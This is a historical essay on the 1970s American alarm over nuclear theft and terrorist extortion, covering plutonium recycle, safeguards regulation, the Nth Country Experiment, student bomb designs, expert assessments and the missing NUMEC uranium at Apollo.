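# The 1970s alarm over nuclear theft and extortion by terrorists, and how its reception compares with that of early AI warnings

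## What people feared in the 1970s, and why then

In the 1970s, some American scientists, lawyers and officials warned that terrorists or criminals might steal plutonium or highly enriched uranium, build a crude atomic bomb, and use it to kill or extort. Nuclear extortion meant demanding money or concessions by threatening a nuclear explosion, a release of radioactive material or some other misuse of stolen material, so an extortionist would not necessarily need a working bomb. Government analysts spoke of the "non-state adversary", a term that covered political extremists, thieves seeking money, disgruntled nuclear workers and disturbed individuals acting alone.

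No attack had prompted the warnings. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Proliferation and Safeguards* (1977), written for the US Congress, found no evidence that any terrorist or criminal group had ever tried to acquire material for a bomb. It still treated the danger as serious, largely because of an industry, still mostly at the planning stage, that would separate plutonium from used reactor fuel and ship it around the country by the ton.

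### How a reactor makes something worth stealing

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of two isotopes, atoms of the same element with different masses. The rarer one, uranium-235, makes up about 0.7 percent and splits readily enough to keep a chain reaction going. Most power reactors need fuel with about 3 percent, so an enrichment plant raises the share. Fuel at that level will not make a bomb. The OTA staff called such a use "impossible, not merely impractical" without a costly and advanced enrichment plant. Highly enriched uranium contains a much larger share of uranium-235, enough for a weapon. In the 1970s, private American firms handled it mainly for naval and research reactors, and ordinary power stations did not use it.

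Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. Reactors inevitably make it because most of their fuel is uranium-238, the most common isotope of uranium. When a uranium-238 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it becomes uranium-239, which turns into plutonium-239 after two radioactive decays. Plutonium-239 splits much as uranium-235 does and can be used in reactor fuel or bombs. After several years in a light-water reactor, the most common type, the spent fuel contains about half a percent plutonium-239.

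A thief could do very little with plutonium still in spent fuel, which is so radioactive that processing it requires remote-handling equipment. OTA judged it "verging on impossible" for a non-state group to turn spent fuel into explosive material. A reprocessing plant chemically separates the plutonium and leftover uranium from the radioactive waste, which, according to an article in Physics Today (1978), removes the greatest technical barrier to diverting plutonium from the fuel cycle into weapons. That matters a good deal if the National Academies are right that obtaining enough sufficiently pure plutonium or highly enriched uranium is the hardest part of developing a nuclear weapon.

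The industry wanted to reprocess spent fuel because the plutonium in it could be used as fuel. Under "plutonium recycle", a fabrication plant would mix the separated plutonium with uranium and send it back to ordinary reactors. The breeder reactor, a more distant prospect, would produce more fuel than it burned, but it could not work without reprocessing. Under the industry's plans for recycle at the time, bomb-usable material would be present at the reprocessing plant, in transit, and at the receiving end of the fabrication plant. OTA noted that designers could remove most of this exposure by putting the two plants on one site, or by never fully separating the plutonium from the uranium.

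Recycling plutonium could not save American consumers much. An article in the December 1976 Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists estimated that uranium and its enrichment would make up only about 10 percent of the delivered cost of nuclear electricity in the 1980s. European countries and Japan, which had less energy of their own, valued the plutonium more highly.

### Safeguards and the agencies in charge of them

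Domestic safeguards are the measures that prevent or detect theft of nuclear material. They consist of physical protection and material accountancy. Physical protection means guards, barriers, alarms, searches and secure transport. Material accountancy means measuring and recording the material so that somebody notices when some of it goes missing. Guards deal with armed gangs, but the records may be the only way to detect an employee who steals a little at a time.

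A nuclear plant's records never exactly match what its staff can measure. Accountants call the gap "material unaccounted for", or MUF. It can come from measurement error, residue in the pipes, or theft, and the figure alone is not enough to tell which. The problem is manageable at reactors, where inspectors can count fuel elements one by one. But reprocessing and enrichment plants handle large flows of material, and OTA concluded that a significant diversion there would be difficult to detect with even the most advanced accounting unless inspectors also relied on surveillance and physical containment. OTA was writing about the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors watch for diversion by governments. The agency had no power to enforce physical security against thieves, and each country set its own standard.

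In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) held the main federal responsibility for civilian nuclear hazards until 1975 (Mazuzan and Walker 1984, *Controlling the Atom*). The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 had opened the field to private companies and let them hold plutonium and enriched uranium, legally termed "special nuclear material". *Cornerback Security* (Wolf 1981) describes the AEC's early approach as relaxed. The commission wrote few security rules because it reasoned that the material was expensive and that firms would guard it to protect their own money. It also relied on harsh criminal penalties, which until 1969 included death. But a firm's interest in protecting its money did not obviously give it enough reason to guard against a theft whose main victims would be the inhabitants of a city. From the mid-1960s the government moved towards detailed requirements.

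The AEC also promoted nuclear power. Congress ended this dual role with an act of 1974. From January 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed and policed private plants, and the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) took over research and the weapons facilities. It was still undecided how many attackers, with what arms and how much inside help, a plant should be able to defeat. The NRC did not define this "threat level" until 1976.

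### Why concern rose when it did

*The Non-State Adversary*, the chapter on terrorists and criminals in OTA's 1977 report, lists the apparent reasons for the growth in public concern, starting with the expansion of nuclear power and the planned use of plutonium fuel. The oil embargo of 1973–74 had pushed governments towards nuclear energy, and in 1974 the AEC issued a draft environmental statement favoring plutonium recycling. That November, Speth, Tamplin and Cochran, a lawyer and two scientists, responded that approval would bring a "dramatic escalation" in the risks of nuclear power. The NRC inherited the decision and hoped to make it in 1977.

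The forecasts of the time were enormous. Between 1974 and 1976 critics and supporters alike argued from projections that gave the United States, by 2020, some 60 plants reprocessing plutonium or making fuel from it, 2,000 reactors, and a plutonium workforce of more than a million people. By mid-1977 forecasters had cut these numbers sharply. *The Non-State Adversary* reproduces the newer projections from the NRC's final environmental statement on recycle:

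| Projected US industry with plutonium recycle | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-water power reactors | 71 | 269 | 507 |
| Reprocessing plants | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Plants making mixed plutonium-uranium fuel | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Plutonium shipments (metric tons) | 5 | 273 | 1,170 |

The statement also forecast a smaller workforce, with 27,000 people in the whole fuel cycle in 2000, of whom at most 20,000 would need security clearances. Even so, the smaller industry would have moved far more plutonium than the existing guards and accountants had ever dealt with, so the lower forecast weakened the grounds for alarm but did not remove them. Even the lower forecast was too high. The National Academies reported that new reactor orders already no longer exceeded cancellations in the later 1970s, and the United States reached 2020 with fewer than a hundred power reactors and no commercial reprocessing.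 A fair part of the fear therefore rested on a mistaken forecast that both sides of the argument shared.

OTA also pointed to the environmental movement, which had not initially opposed nuclear power. A leading environmentalist said in 1967 that most conservationists might welcome nuclear plants, which do not pollute the air. The NRC's short history of its own field describes how that goodwill faded. A dispute arose in the late 1960s over the hot water that plants discharged into rivers, which the AEC said it had no legal authority to regulate. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at an AEC-funded laboratory, estimated that if everyone in the country received the permitted radiation dose, it would cause 17,000 extra cancers a year. Most specialists thought the real risks of plant emissions were far smaller, but the AEC tightened its limits.

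Those quarrels, though unrelated to theft, produced an organized opposition that was scrutinizing the AEC's other assurances. Some of the same people moved from one issue to the next. Tamplin, who estimated the cancers in 1969, attacked plutonium recycle in 1974.

International terrorism was the cause most visible to the public. RAND, a policy institute that worked largely for the US government, compiled a chronology of attacks from 1968 onward (*Terrorism Research*), and OTA used the data to show that incidents and deaths were both climbing steeply. More than 140 organizations from nearly 50 countries or disputed territories had taken part in the attacks, though some of the organizations' names were fictitious. Blair and Brewer (1977) wrote that terrorism had grown within the decade from "esoteric" to a predominant means of settling conflicts.

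International terrorist incidents had killed about 1,000 people since 1968, by OTA's count, while about 20,000 people were murdered every year in the United States alone. Nor did attention closely follow the number of deaths. Some observers thought terrorism had declined in 1976, when it had risen, because there were more assassinations but fewer hostage-takings, which stay in the news for days or weeks. *Who you gonna call?* (Oman 2014) recounts that a 1974 extortion attempt involving a supposed nuclear bomb led the US government to set up a Nuclear Emergency Search Team of specialists who could find and disarm such a weapon.

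The last item on OTA's list is falling trust in institutions. Citizens who might once have accepted an official's word that security was adequate had become more skeptical after the events of the previous 15 years. OTA offered no polling to support this, but the NRC's history includes a good example from the nuclear field. In late 1970 and early 1971, small-scale tests suggested that emergency cooling water might fail to reach an overheating reactor core. The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and from the congressional committee that oversaw it. When the news came out, it strengthened the charge that the commission cared more about promoting reactors than about safety.

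OTA put nuclear growth first among these causes and did not rank the rest. Only the spread of plutonium would have made a bomb easier to get. The rise of terrorism made it easier to imagine who might want one. Environmental opposition and distrust affected how many people listened to the warnings, but had no bearing on whether the danger was real.

### Taylor, Willrich and Jenkins

The physicist Theodore Taylor (1925–2004) joined the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in 1949 and became one of its most gifted bomb designers. He designed some of the smallest and some of the most powerful fission weapons in the American program. In 1964 he became deputy director of the Defense Atomic Support Agency, where he managed the nuclear weapons inventory. He had come to fear the consequences of his work, and after leaving government he worked to keep nuclear explosives from spreading.

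Mason Willrich was a lawyer. According to UVA Law's *Biographical Information*, he was assistant general counsel of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency before he joined the University of Virginia in 1965, where he taught atomic energy law among other subjects. He and Taylor wrote the best-known statement of the alarm, *Nuclear theft* (Willrich and Taylor, 1974), for the Ford Foundation's Energy Policy Project.

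Brian Jenkins came to the subject as a researcher of political violence. He had been a captain in the Green Berets and served in Vietnam. According to the Mineta Transportation Institute, his degrees were in fine arts and history. He directed RAND's research on political violence from 1972 to 1989 and helped develop its chronology of attacks.

Taylor and Willrich argued mainly about whether a small group could get hold of nuclear material and build a bomb. Jenkins argued mainly about whether terrorists would want to, which he doubted. The two arguments are compatible, and *The Non-State Adversary* comes close to accepting both when it remarks on the uncertainty "between what can be done and what will be done". OTA had ties to both sides, since Taylor and Willrich sat on the report's advisory panel and RAND was a contractor, although the panel also included a General Electric representative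 and did not have to endorse the result.

### Timeline, mid-1960s to 1980

- Mid-1960s: The AEC began to rely less on the material's value and more on security rules.
- 1966: A loss of material at a private plant put the possibility of theft before the AEC.
- 1968: RAND's chronology of international terrorism starts with this year.
- 1970: The United States ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.
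- 1972: Jenkins took charge of RAND's research on political violence.
- October 1973: The Arab oil embargo began.
- 1974: Willrich and Taylor published *Nuclear Theft*.
- May 1974: India tested a nuclear device.
- August 1974: The AEC's draft environmental statement backed plutonium recycle.
- January 1975: The NRC and ERDA replaced the AEC.
- May 1975: Willrich wrote that security for US bomb material was insufficient, in an article that Drollette (2014), in *Nuclear terrorism*, revisits.
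- October 1975: Jenkins published the paper "Will Terrorists Go Nuclear?"
- January 1976: A US intelligence committee judged nuclear terrorism unlikely "in the next year or two", as Oman reports.
- January 1976: The NRC began a special review of safeguards at 15 licensed facilities.
- March 1977: The NRC proposed security clearances for workers at private reactors.
- April 1977: President Carter deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely.
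- June 1977: OTA published its report.
- January 1979: A temporary worker took low-enriched uranium from a North Carolina fuel plant and demanded $100,000, in what Wolf calls the one certain nuclear theft to that date.
- March 1979: A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.
- March 1980: Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office reviewed the means of detecting diversion, in GAO's *Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing and the Problems of Safeguarding* (1980).
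- June 1980: Congress made sabotage of a nuclear reactor a federal crime.

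## The technical argument that a small group could build a bomb

At the Defense Atomic Support Agency, Taylor could read classified documents on the security of the government's nuclear materials. According to Sheff's *Theodore B. Taylor*, they convinced him that security was lax enough for a terrorist group to build a bomb. He spent a year pressing for strict safeguards inside the government, without success, and in 1966 began to argue in public. In 1974 he and Willrich set out the argument at length in *Nuclear Theft*.

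Reduced to its steps, it runs roughly like this:

1. The physical principles of a fission bomb are public.
2. A small group with the right skills and enough material could use those principles to make a crude bomb. It would be inefficient, and its makers could not predict its force, but it could still kill a great many people.
3. No such group could produce the plutonium or highly enriched uranium itself, so it would have to steal or buy it.
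4. The civilian nuclear industry would soon be separating, storing and shipping large amounts of such material.
5. Theft is therefore the step to block, and the time to block it is before the industry grows.

The argument leaves motive, Jenkins's subject, to one side.

Few people disputed that the principles of the bomb were public. Burr (2003), in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*, quotes General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, testifying in 1945 that the "big secret" was that the bomb had gone off. Groves thought the world's physicists learned more from that fact than they could have from anything else.

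There was also little dispute that a small group could not make its own material. The Office of Technology Assessment looked for the cheapest way for a country without advanced industry to produce plutonium for weapons. Even the smallest plants it considered would cost several tens of millions of dollars, well beyond what a gang could afford.

The claim about civilian industry depended on plutonium recycle going ahead. A policy study excerpted in CCNR's *Findings on Plutonium*, a collection compiled by Canadian critics of nuclear power, says that a highly organized terrorist group "might" be able to make a crude weapon from stolen material. It adds that the danger would arise only if the industry took up recycle or introduced reactors that needed highly enriched uranium. This slightly understated the danger, since private American firms already handled highly enriched uranium, but the study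 was right about where most of the future danger lay.

Most of the technical dispute was about the remaining claim, that a small group could turn stolen material into a bomb. Even if this claim was false, theft would have been worth preventing, because an extortionist would not need a finished weapon. The claim mattered mainly because it affected how bad the worst case could be, and so how much a country should spend to guard against it.

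### The two books of 1974

Willrich and Taylor begin *Nuclear Theft* with the weapon. Their boldest claim is that, under conceivable circumstances, a few people who had the material, "possibly even one person working alone", could design and build a crude fission bomb within several weeks. They then follow nuclear fuel from plant to plant and identify the stages when it is in a form worth stealing. They also consider who might steal it, from a single employee to criminal and terrorist groups. They write that a successful theft "could enable a small group to threaten the lives of many people", as well as the social order of a country and the security of other nations.

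Stricter secrecy about bombs would not help much, because nobody could make the physics secret again, but a government could control where the material went. They therefore proposed to keep everything usable in a weapon physically contained at every stage, including transport, so that none of it could leave authorized channels without setting off a response. They did not ask the country to give up nuclear power, and they thought that good safeguards would add only a little to its cost. They objected that the country was about to build a very large industry assuming that someone would work out the security later.

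John McPhee, a writer for The New Yorker, published *The Curve of Binding Energy* the same year. According to Linda Hall Library's *Scientist of the Day*, he and Taylor spent a year visiting reactor plants, military installations and other places that might have uranium-235 or plutonium lying about. The magazine serialized the book before its publication.

McPhee's book rests on the same technical claims as *Nuclear Theft*, but it follows one of the country's best bomb designers through real facilities as he explains why they worry him. This account reached people who would never have read a policy study for the Ford Foundation. The television film and the student paper described below both grew out of McPhee's book.

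Neither book could prove its central claim. Taylor knew a great deal about how small and simple a bomb could be, but the law forbade him to publish the details, and he would have had obvious reasons to withhold them anyway. Readers therefore had to decide how far to trust his judgement. Critics of plutonium recycle trusted it completely, and by the autumn of 1974 they were writing that to design and make a crude explosive was "no longer a difficult task technically". The natural check for more sceptical readers was to find somebody with no access to secrets and see how far he got.

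### The Nth Country Experiment

The government had already done this in the 1960s and had kept nearly all of the results secret. American officials then worried less about terrorists than about the "Nth country", the next state to get the bomb. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that the world might have 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. In the spring of 1964, a few months before China's first test, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, set out to learn whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could produce a credible design using only unclassified technology (quoted by the Nuclear Museum).

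The fullest account comes from the National Security Archive (2025), which obtains and publishes government records. Livermore chose two recent physics PhDs, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden, another new PhD, joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966 for a regular job at the laboratory.

The physicists could read anything in the open literature, use Livermore's computers for their calculations and ask for unclassified technical support. They could not use classified information, but they needed security clearances because American law treated any weapon design they came up with as secret from the moment it existed. An informal committee supervised the work and communicated with them only in writing. The managers feared that in conversation the physicists could tell from a surprised look that they were close to a right answer.

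The rules required a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield, meaning that even a few such weapons would affect a small nation's foreign relations. The physicists chose the harder of the two types of bomb that the United States had used in 1945, because they thought it had more potential for later development and found it the more interesting problem. They conceded that they could have submitted a design for the easier type much sooner. Two Livermore scientists who reviewed the work, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, remarked that this was a logical choice for a scientist, but that the government of an Nth country might care more about quick results than about an appealing problem.

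Livermore had expected the job to take a year. The physicists had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and a final draft report in December 1966, and the experiment ended with a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. The total effort was about three man-years. Dobson and Selden then spent months giving briefings in the style of a television newscast to officials at the CIA, the State Department, the AEC and elsewhere.

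#### Did the design work?

Nobody built the device, and the Energy Department has blacked out the conclusions about whether it was practical, so the outcome is still uncertain. The designers thought their bomb was credible without a test, though they saw no way to claim the same for a hydrogen bomb. In a 1967 notice, the State Department called the design "workable". Dobson recalled decades later that James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the report, had taken the two designers aside after their last presentation and told them the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. In 2003, Burr accepted the participants' view that the experiment had succeeded.

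Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, does not accept it. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, went through the surviving fragments of the critique by Eby and Germain. They report that the laboratory's own detailed calculations, made with computer codes that the young physicists could not use, disagreed with two of the physicists' figures. They also call confidence in the expected yield unwarranted. Wellerstein found no sign in the summary report that anyone except the designers expected the bomb to work as planned. He also points out that "same order of magnitude as Hiroshima" could cover a wide range of outcomes. His own guess, which he labels a hunch, is a yield of no more than a few kilotons, if any. (A kiloton is the explosive force of a thousand tons of TNT.)

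A document that the National Security Archive has since published is some evidence against his view. When Frank introduced the classified briefings, he told his audience that the only unclassified facts about the experiment were that the physicists had worked entirely from unclassified sources and that the experiment was a success. Frank had edited the volume that contained the critique, so he knew what the laboratory's calculations showed. But he gave no grounds that a reader can check today, and "success" might mean only that the design was plausible.

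This disagreement has only a limited effect on Taylor's argument that terrorists could cause mass death with an explosion well under one kiloton in the wrong place. A bomb of a kiloton or two would have been a poor result for a small nation that hoped to deter its neighbours, but it was more than Taylor's argument required. Wellerstein's sceptical guess is compatible with that argument unless the yield was close to zero.

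#### How much it tells us about terrorists

The experiment is good evidence that the principles were public. Three people with no background in weapons worked out a serious design in three years from what they could find in libraries. They noted that, unlike the wartime scientists at Los Alamos, they knew a bomb was possible and could draw on two decades of published work in the relevant sciences.

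The Energy Department censored the entire list of publications that the physicists had read, although every item on it was unclassified. Officials evidently believed that the list would save a bomb-maker a good deal of trouble. If they were right, the public information was not easy to find and put together.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about terrorists. The physicists assumed that their imaginary country would have laboratories, explosives plants, workshops and a supply of plutonium, and a terrorist group would have to arrange much of this for itself. According to a cost appendix, plutonium would be the major expense, at about $60 million for the plants that produced it and perhaps $10 million a year to run them with a staff of several hundred. This fits Taylor's view that getting the material is the hard part.

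The participants were not typical either. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested that they could not. Livermore hired selectively, especially for postdoctoral positions, and he placed the three in the top quartile of American PhD physicists. Many people in the world could still have done the same, but few of them were also likely to join a terrorist group.

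In other respects the physicists made things harder for themselves than a terrorist would, by aiming at a military yield and choosing the more difficult type of bomb. Wellerstein therefore concludes that the experiment is probably useless as evidence for or against terrorists' ability to build a bomb. That seems slightly too strong, since the result does bear on whether outsiders could understand the physics, but it is a fair warning against the way people have often cited the experiment.

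This could do little to inform the public argument of the 1970s, because the government declassified part of the summary report only in 1995. People without security clearances argued instead about two students.

### The student designs of the mid-1970s

GBH's *The Plutonium Connection* (1975), an hour-long episode of the public television series NOVA, was about Taylor's question of how likely terrorists were to steal reactor plutonium and use it in a homemade bomb for blackmail. John Angier (1975), who wrote and produced it, built the case around a 20-year-old student who had designed a bomb from unclassified information. The station's archive dates the episode to 15 February 1975, while TheTVDB's entry, *The Plutonium Connection* (2009), lists 9 March as the first airing.

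Descriptions of the film tend to overstate what the student did. A university library's catalogue entry, for example, says he developed "an atomic bomb with materials which are readily available". He produced only a design, and the necessary materials were not readily available. Taylor's whole case for guarding plutonium rested on the difficulty of getting it, and he did not believe, as the entry implies, that anyone could already have a bomb.

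John Aristotle Phillips, a physics student at Princeton, became much better known. He had transferred from Berkeley and read McPhee's book in a seminar on arms control. In *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, a recollection in the Princeton alumni magazine, Lange describes him as the volunteer who wore the tiger costume at football games, ran a student pizza business, and badly needed a good grade. Phillips decided to test Taylor's claim on himself. He reasoned that if a below-average student could design a plausible bomb on paper, almost any intelligent person could, and the government would have to take better care of its plutonium.

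The physicist Freeman Dyson, who taught the seminar with Harold Feiveson and had worked with Taylor years before, agreed to advise Phillips on the condition that he provide no classified information. Phillips handed in the paper in May 1976. Lange remembers it as the term paper for the seminar, while other accounts call it Phillips's independent research project for that year. Dyson gave it an A and took it out of circulation.

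Some press stories wrongly implied that Phillips had discovered secrets, or even that he had built a weapon. His point was that there were no important secrets left to discover. Lange recalls that people on campus argued for months about whether the bomb would have worked.

Dyson thought they were asking the wrong question. He later wrote that Phillips had mastered one part of the physics quickly and competently, but that the sketch of the bomb was "far too sketchy" for anyone to say whether it would explode. Dyson got "the shivers" from the other part of the paper, which described how Phillips, at twenty, had collected his information quickly and with little effort.

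Both student projects seem to be decent evidence that an outsider could gather the published physics and reach a rough sketch in far less than the three man-years spent at Livermore, but very little evidence that the result would work. Phillips's "below average" label also needs some discounting. He was a physics student at Princeton whose father was a professor of engineering, and his adviser, Dyson, was among the leading physicists of his time, even if Dyson kept his promise.

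### What a paper design leaves untested

Everyone who took part in these exercises stopped at the point where a real group would have to start building. Wellerstein observes that drawing a bomb is far easier than producing the material, making the parts and assembling the device without killing oneself. A terrorist group that stole its material would not have to produce it, but would still have to make the parts and assemble them. It would be handling toxic, radioactive and explosive substances, probably without having practised with the real materials.

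#### Skill that nobody writes down

In his briefings, Frank described a common postwar belief that the bomb had a secret which a spy could pass to another country on a few sheets of paper. He said stolen blueprints might well convey some basic facts, but most technical people would consider knowledge and understanding much harder to transfer. The National Security Archive connects this with what sociologists of science call tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire through practice and by working beside others who already have it. Three newcomers also lack the senior colleagues who, in an established weapons laboratory, check each designer's proposals and can point out which mistakes matter.

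This is perhaps the most serious objection to the argument that a small group could build a bomb from public physics. It still applies to a crude weapon, which also has to go off, but less strongly, because much of what experienced designers know is how to make bombs smaller, lighter and more dependable.

#### Confidence

The American and Soviet governments trusted their weapons because they had run a very large number of nuclear tests and adjusted their calculations to match the results. A group with one device and no tests could not have the same confidence. Wellerstein considers gaining that confidence the hardest part of designing a nuclear weapon since 1945, and notes that people made the same criticism of Phillips's design.

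How much this would deter a terrorist depends on what he wants, which physics can't determine. A general needs to know what his weapon will do, and an extortionist needs other people to believe in it. Someone who only wants to kill might accept a fair chance of failure. But a group that had spent years and risked its members' lives to get the material would have only one attempt, and might well prefer a method it understood.

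#### Secrecy and teamwork

Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden worked openly, on salary, in a government laboratory for three years. A terrorist group would have to recruit people with several unusual skills, keep them together and stop all of them from talking. If the plant's staff noticed the theft, the group would also have to finish the bomb while the police and the army searched for its members.

A student working alone provides no evidence about any of these requirements. Each may be manageable on its own, but the group needs to meet all of them, and a failure at any point could end the project. Taylor argued that a capable group could exist, which could be true even if such groups were very rare.

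### The dispute among the experts

William Higinbotham reviewed both 1974 books for physicists. He had worked at Los Alamos during the war and now worked on safeguards at Brookhaven National Laboratory. He already took theft seriously in 1969, when he wrote in Physics Today that a company could insure itself against the theft of its uranium or plutonium, but that insurance could not make up for losing control of a nuclear weapon. In *A bomb designer's treatise, and his profile* (1974), he credited the two books with contributing to an "upsurge of interest in safeguards", a subject that had replaced reactor safety in the public eye that year.

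Higinbotham's record shows that a specialist could agree that theft would be a disaster, and want better safeguards, without accepting that a bomb would be easy to build. Much of the disagreement among experts was about how many people it would take, what training they would need, how long the work would last, and how likely it was to succeed.

#### OTA's judgement in 1977

The Office of Technology Assessment could put such questions to people who had seen the classified evidence. It set up a task force on nuclear weapons under J. Carson Mark of Los Alamos, who had helped Taylor get his first job there. The other members were Thomas Cook of the Sandia weapons laboratory, the Harvard chemist George Kistiakowsky, Taylor himself, and Selden, who had taken part in the Nth Country Experiment ten years earlier.

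OTA considered national programs and small groups separately. A country that wanted bombs with predictable and reliable yields, without testing them, would need more than a dozen well-trained and very competent people with experience in several fields. It would also need a place to test explosives and an existing scientific and technical base. If it ran the program properly, it might succeed in about two years for a few tens of millions of dollars, not counting the nuclear material.

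OTA was more tentative about small groups. It concluded that a few people, none of whom had ever had access to classified literature, "could possibly" design and build a crude nuclear explosive if they had the material. It saw a clear possibility that a clever and competent group's device would produce a significant nuclear explosion.

These two findings are consistent because they concern weapons built to different standards. The country in OTA's example needs a dozen experts because it wants to know in advance what its weapon will do, and most of the extra people, money and time go towards that. A handful of amateurs might build a bomb without them by giving up that assurance. People who disagreed in the 1970s about how hard bombs were to make could therefore both have been right, if those who said it was hard had an arsenal in mind and those who said it was easy meant a single crude device.

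OTA also found that a national effort's success would depend more on the strengths and weaknesses of the particular people involved than on the country's technological base. This is presumably even more true of a group of four or five. That makes the danger hard to estimate, because an outsider could learn little from a group's size and funds about whether it had the one or two people it needed.

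#### The 1987 paper

Ten years later, *Can Terrorists Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Mark, Taylor, Eyster and colleagues, 1987) came closest to settling the question. It was written for a private international task force on preventing nuclear terrorism. All five authors had worked at Los Alamos, and together they covered the main specialties of weapons work.

They concluded that a group that had never designed or built a nuclear weapon could construct a crude one if it met several requirements. It would need people with knowledge and skills well beyond those of a gang able to hijack a truck or raid a plant. They thought it could hardly manage with fewer than three or four specialists and might well need more. The work would be dangerous for the group, and failing to foresee the dangers could end the project, but careful people could deal with them. A group that wanted a weapon ready soon after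 the theft would have to start preparing long beforehand.

The 1987 paper, which Taylor also signed, partly retreats from *Nuclear Theft*. In 1974 he and Willrich had allowed that one person working alone might build a bomb in several weeks. The 1987 paper calls it exceedingly unlikely that any individual, even after years of preparation, could acquire the whole range of skills with enough confidence to proceed. It also puts much more weight on planning. But Taylor had not changed his mind on the main point, and his more cautious colleagues now agreed with him that the remaining obstacles for a competent team with enough material were serious but not prohibitive.

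Sceptics could find these conditions reassuring, because a group of specialists that spends a long time preparing has more chances to quarrel, make mistakes or attract an informer than the lone genius of the newspaper stories. Taylor's side could reply that securing the material still mattered, since a government can count and guard plutonium more easily than it can keep track of everyone who might know how to make a bomb from it.

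Selden came to a similar view from his own experience. In a 2003 interview quoted by the National Security Archive, he said it was "certainly possible" for a terrorist group to develop a nuclear weapon if its members were "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources.

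## What inspections and audits of nuclear plants found

If Taylor was right, theft was the step to block, so much depended on how well American plants protected their plutonium and highly enriched uranium. This was easier to check than whether a small group could build a bomb, because an auditor could visit a plant, try the locks and compare the books with the contents of the vault. Government auditors and regulators did so several times between 1965 and 1977 and found serious weaknesses at many plants, including some that were following the rules.

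### Before 1966: relying on the price

Until 1966, the AEC relied on the high price of nuclear material to motivate its licensees to protect it and gave them no specific instructions for doing so, according to GAO's *Improvements Needed in the Program for the Protection of Special Nuclear Material*, a 1973 report by Congress's auditors. A pound of plutonium was worth about $4,550, and a pound of uranium between $1,080 and $6,000, depending on its isotopes. According to Wolf, postwar security was mainly meant to keep weapons information from the Eastern bloc, and theft was not a pressing issue.

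A company that lost uranium had to pay for it, which gave it a reason to limit its losses. But once it had paid, nobody had much reason to find out where the uranium had gone. The AEC's staff recognized this weakness in February 1966, when they told the commissioners in a briefing about a Pennsylvania plant that the accounting system rested on "a presumption of honesty and financial responsibility" and might miss a deliberate, systematic diversion.

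### The missing uranium at Apollo

The plant, in the small town of Apollo, belonged to the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation, or NUMEC. Zalman Shapiro, a chemist who had helped develop the reactor for the first nuclear submarine, founded the company in 1957. NUMEC made reactor fuel from enriched uranium. It also recovered uranium from scrap, as the NRC's *Inquiry into the Testimony of the Executive Director for Operations* (1978) describes.

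Much of the highly enriched uranium at Apollo was leased from the government. In early 1965 the AEC's Oak Ridge office took a routine inventory and found a significant shortage. According to Mattson in *The NUMEC Affair*, a collection of declassified documents, the AEC sent its own accounting experts that November, and in 1966 they concluded that 178 kilograms of uranium-235 had gone missing since the plant opened. They could attribute a little under half of this to known kinds of processing loss, but could not explain the other 93.8 kilograms.

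NUMEC paid for the uranium but maintained that the unexplained part was processing loss too. This is plausible because uranium leaves a plant on filters, in drains and in buried waste, and nobody measures these losses well. The plant also handled a great deal of uranium. GAO reviewed the case in 1967 and put total losses through 1966 at about 260 kilograms, or 1.2 percent of what NUMEC had received. When a later owner dismantled the plant, the NRC expected 337 kilograms to remain unaccounted for at the end, so uranium left in the building evidently did not account for all the missing material, though buried waste still might. Thomas (2017), in *Nuclear material doled out 'like it was candy' 50 years ago*, a local newspaper report, suggests that digging up the company's old waste dump may be the only way to settle the matter.

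The rival explanation is that somebody diverted the uranium to Israel for its nuclear weapons program. Shapiro was a strong supporter of Israel, and NUMEC had formed a joint venture with the Israeli Atomic Energy Commission. In September 1968 four Israelis with links to their country's intelligence services visited the plant. Glenn Seaborg, a former chairman of the AEC, recorded in his diary that the CIA had found highly enriched uranium traceable to the United States near the Israeli nuclear complex at Dimona. In 1980 a former NUMEC employee told the FBI that one night in early 1965 he had seen armed strangers loading what looked like canisters of highly enriched uranium onto a truck, with a shipping manifest for Israel.

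Mattson calls all this "strong but not incontrovertible" evidence of a diversion. In *Did Israel steal bomb-grade uranium from the United States?*, Gilinsky and Mattson (2014), both former NRC officials, write that the evidence has persuaded them that Israel stole the uranium. In *Sometimes Major Violations of Nuclear Security Get Ignored*, Gilinsky writes that this conclusion is beyond reasonable doubt.

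That seems too strong for what is public. The witness came forward 15 years after the event, after the plant's new owner had fired him. The CIA has not released its analysis of the samples from Dimona. Mattson argues that their unusually high enrichment would identify the uranium as American naval reactor fuel, which NUMEC processed. But that would point to Apollo only if no other handler of naval fuel had lost any. According to FAS's *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified*, FBI agents told GAO in 1978 that they had circumstantial information but "no substantive proof". The Justice Department never charged Shapiro, who died in 2016. The CIA and the FBI also withheld information from GAO's auditors. In a letter, GAO (1979) answered a congressman who had asked what legal authority the two agencies had for doing so.

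The investigators also started late. In February 1966 Seaborg told Congress that an FBI inquiry was not warranted, because there was no evidence or suspicion of a crime. The FBI interviewed Shapiro that June about whether he should have registered as a foreign agent, but did not ask him about the missing uranium. The AEC's staff recommended saying that the commission had no evidence of a diversion but could not say "unequivocally" that none had occurred. The NRC took almost the same position in 1978, after a dozen years of investigations.

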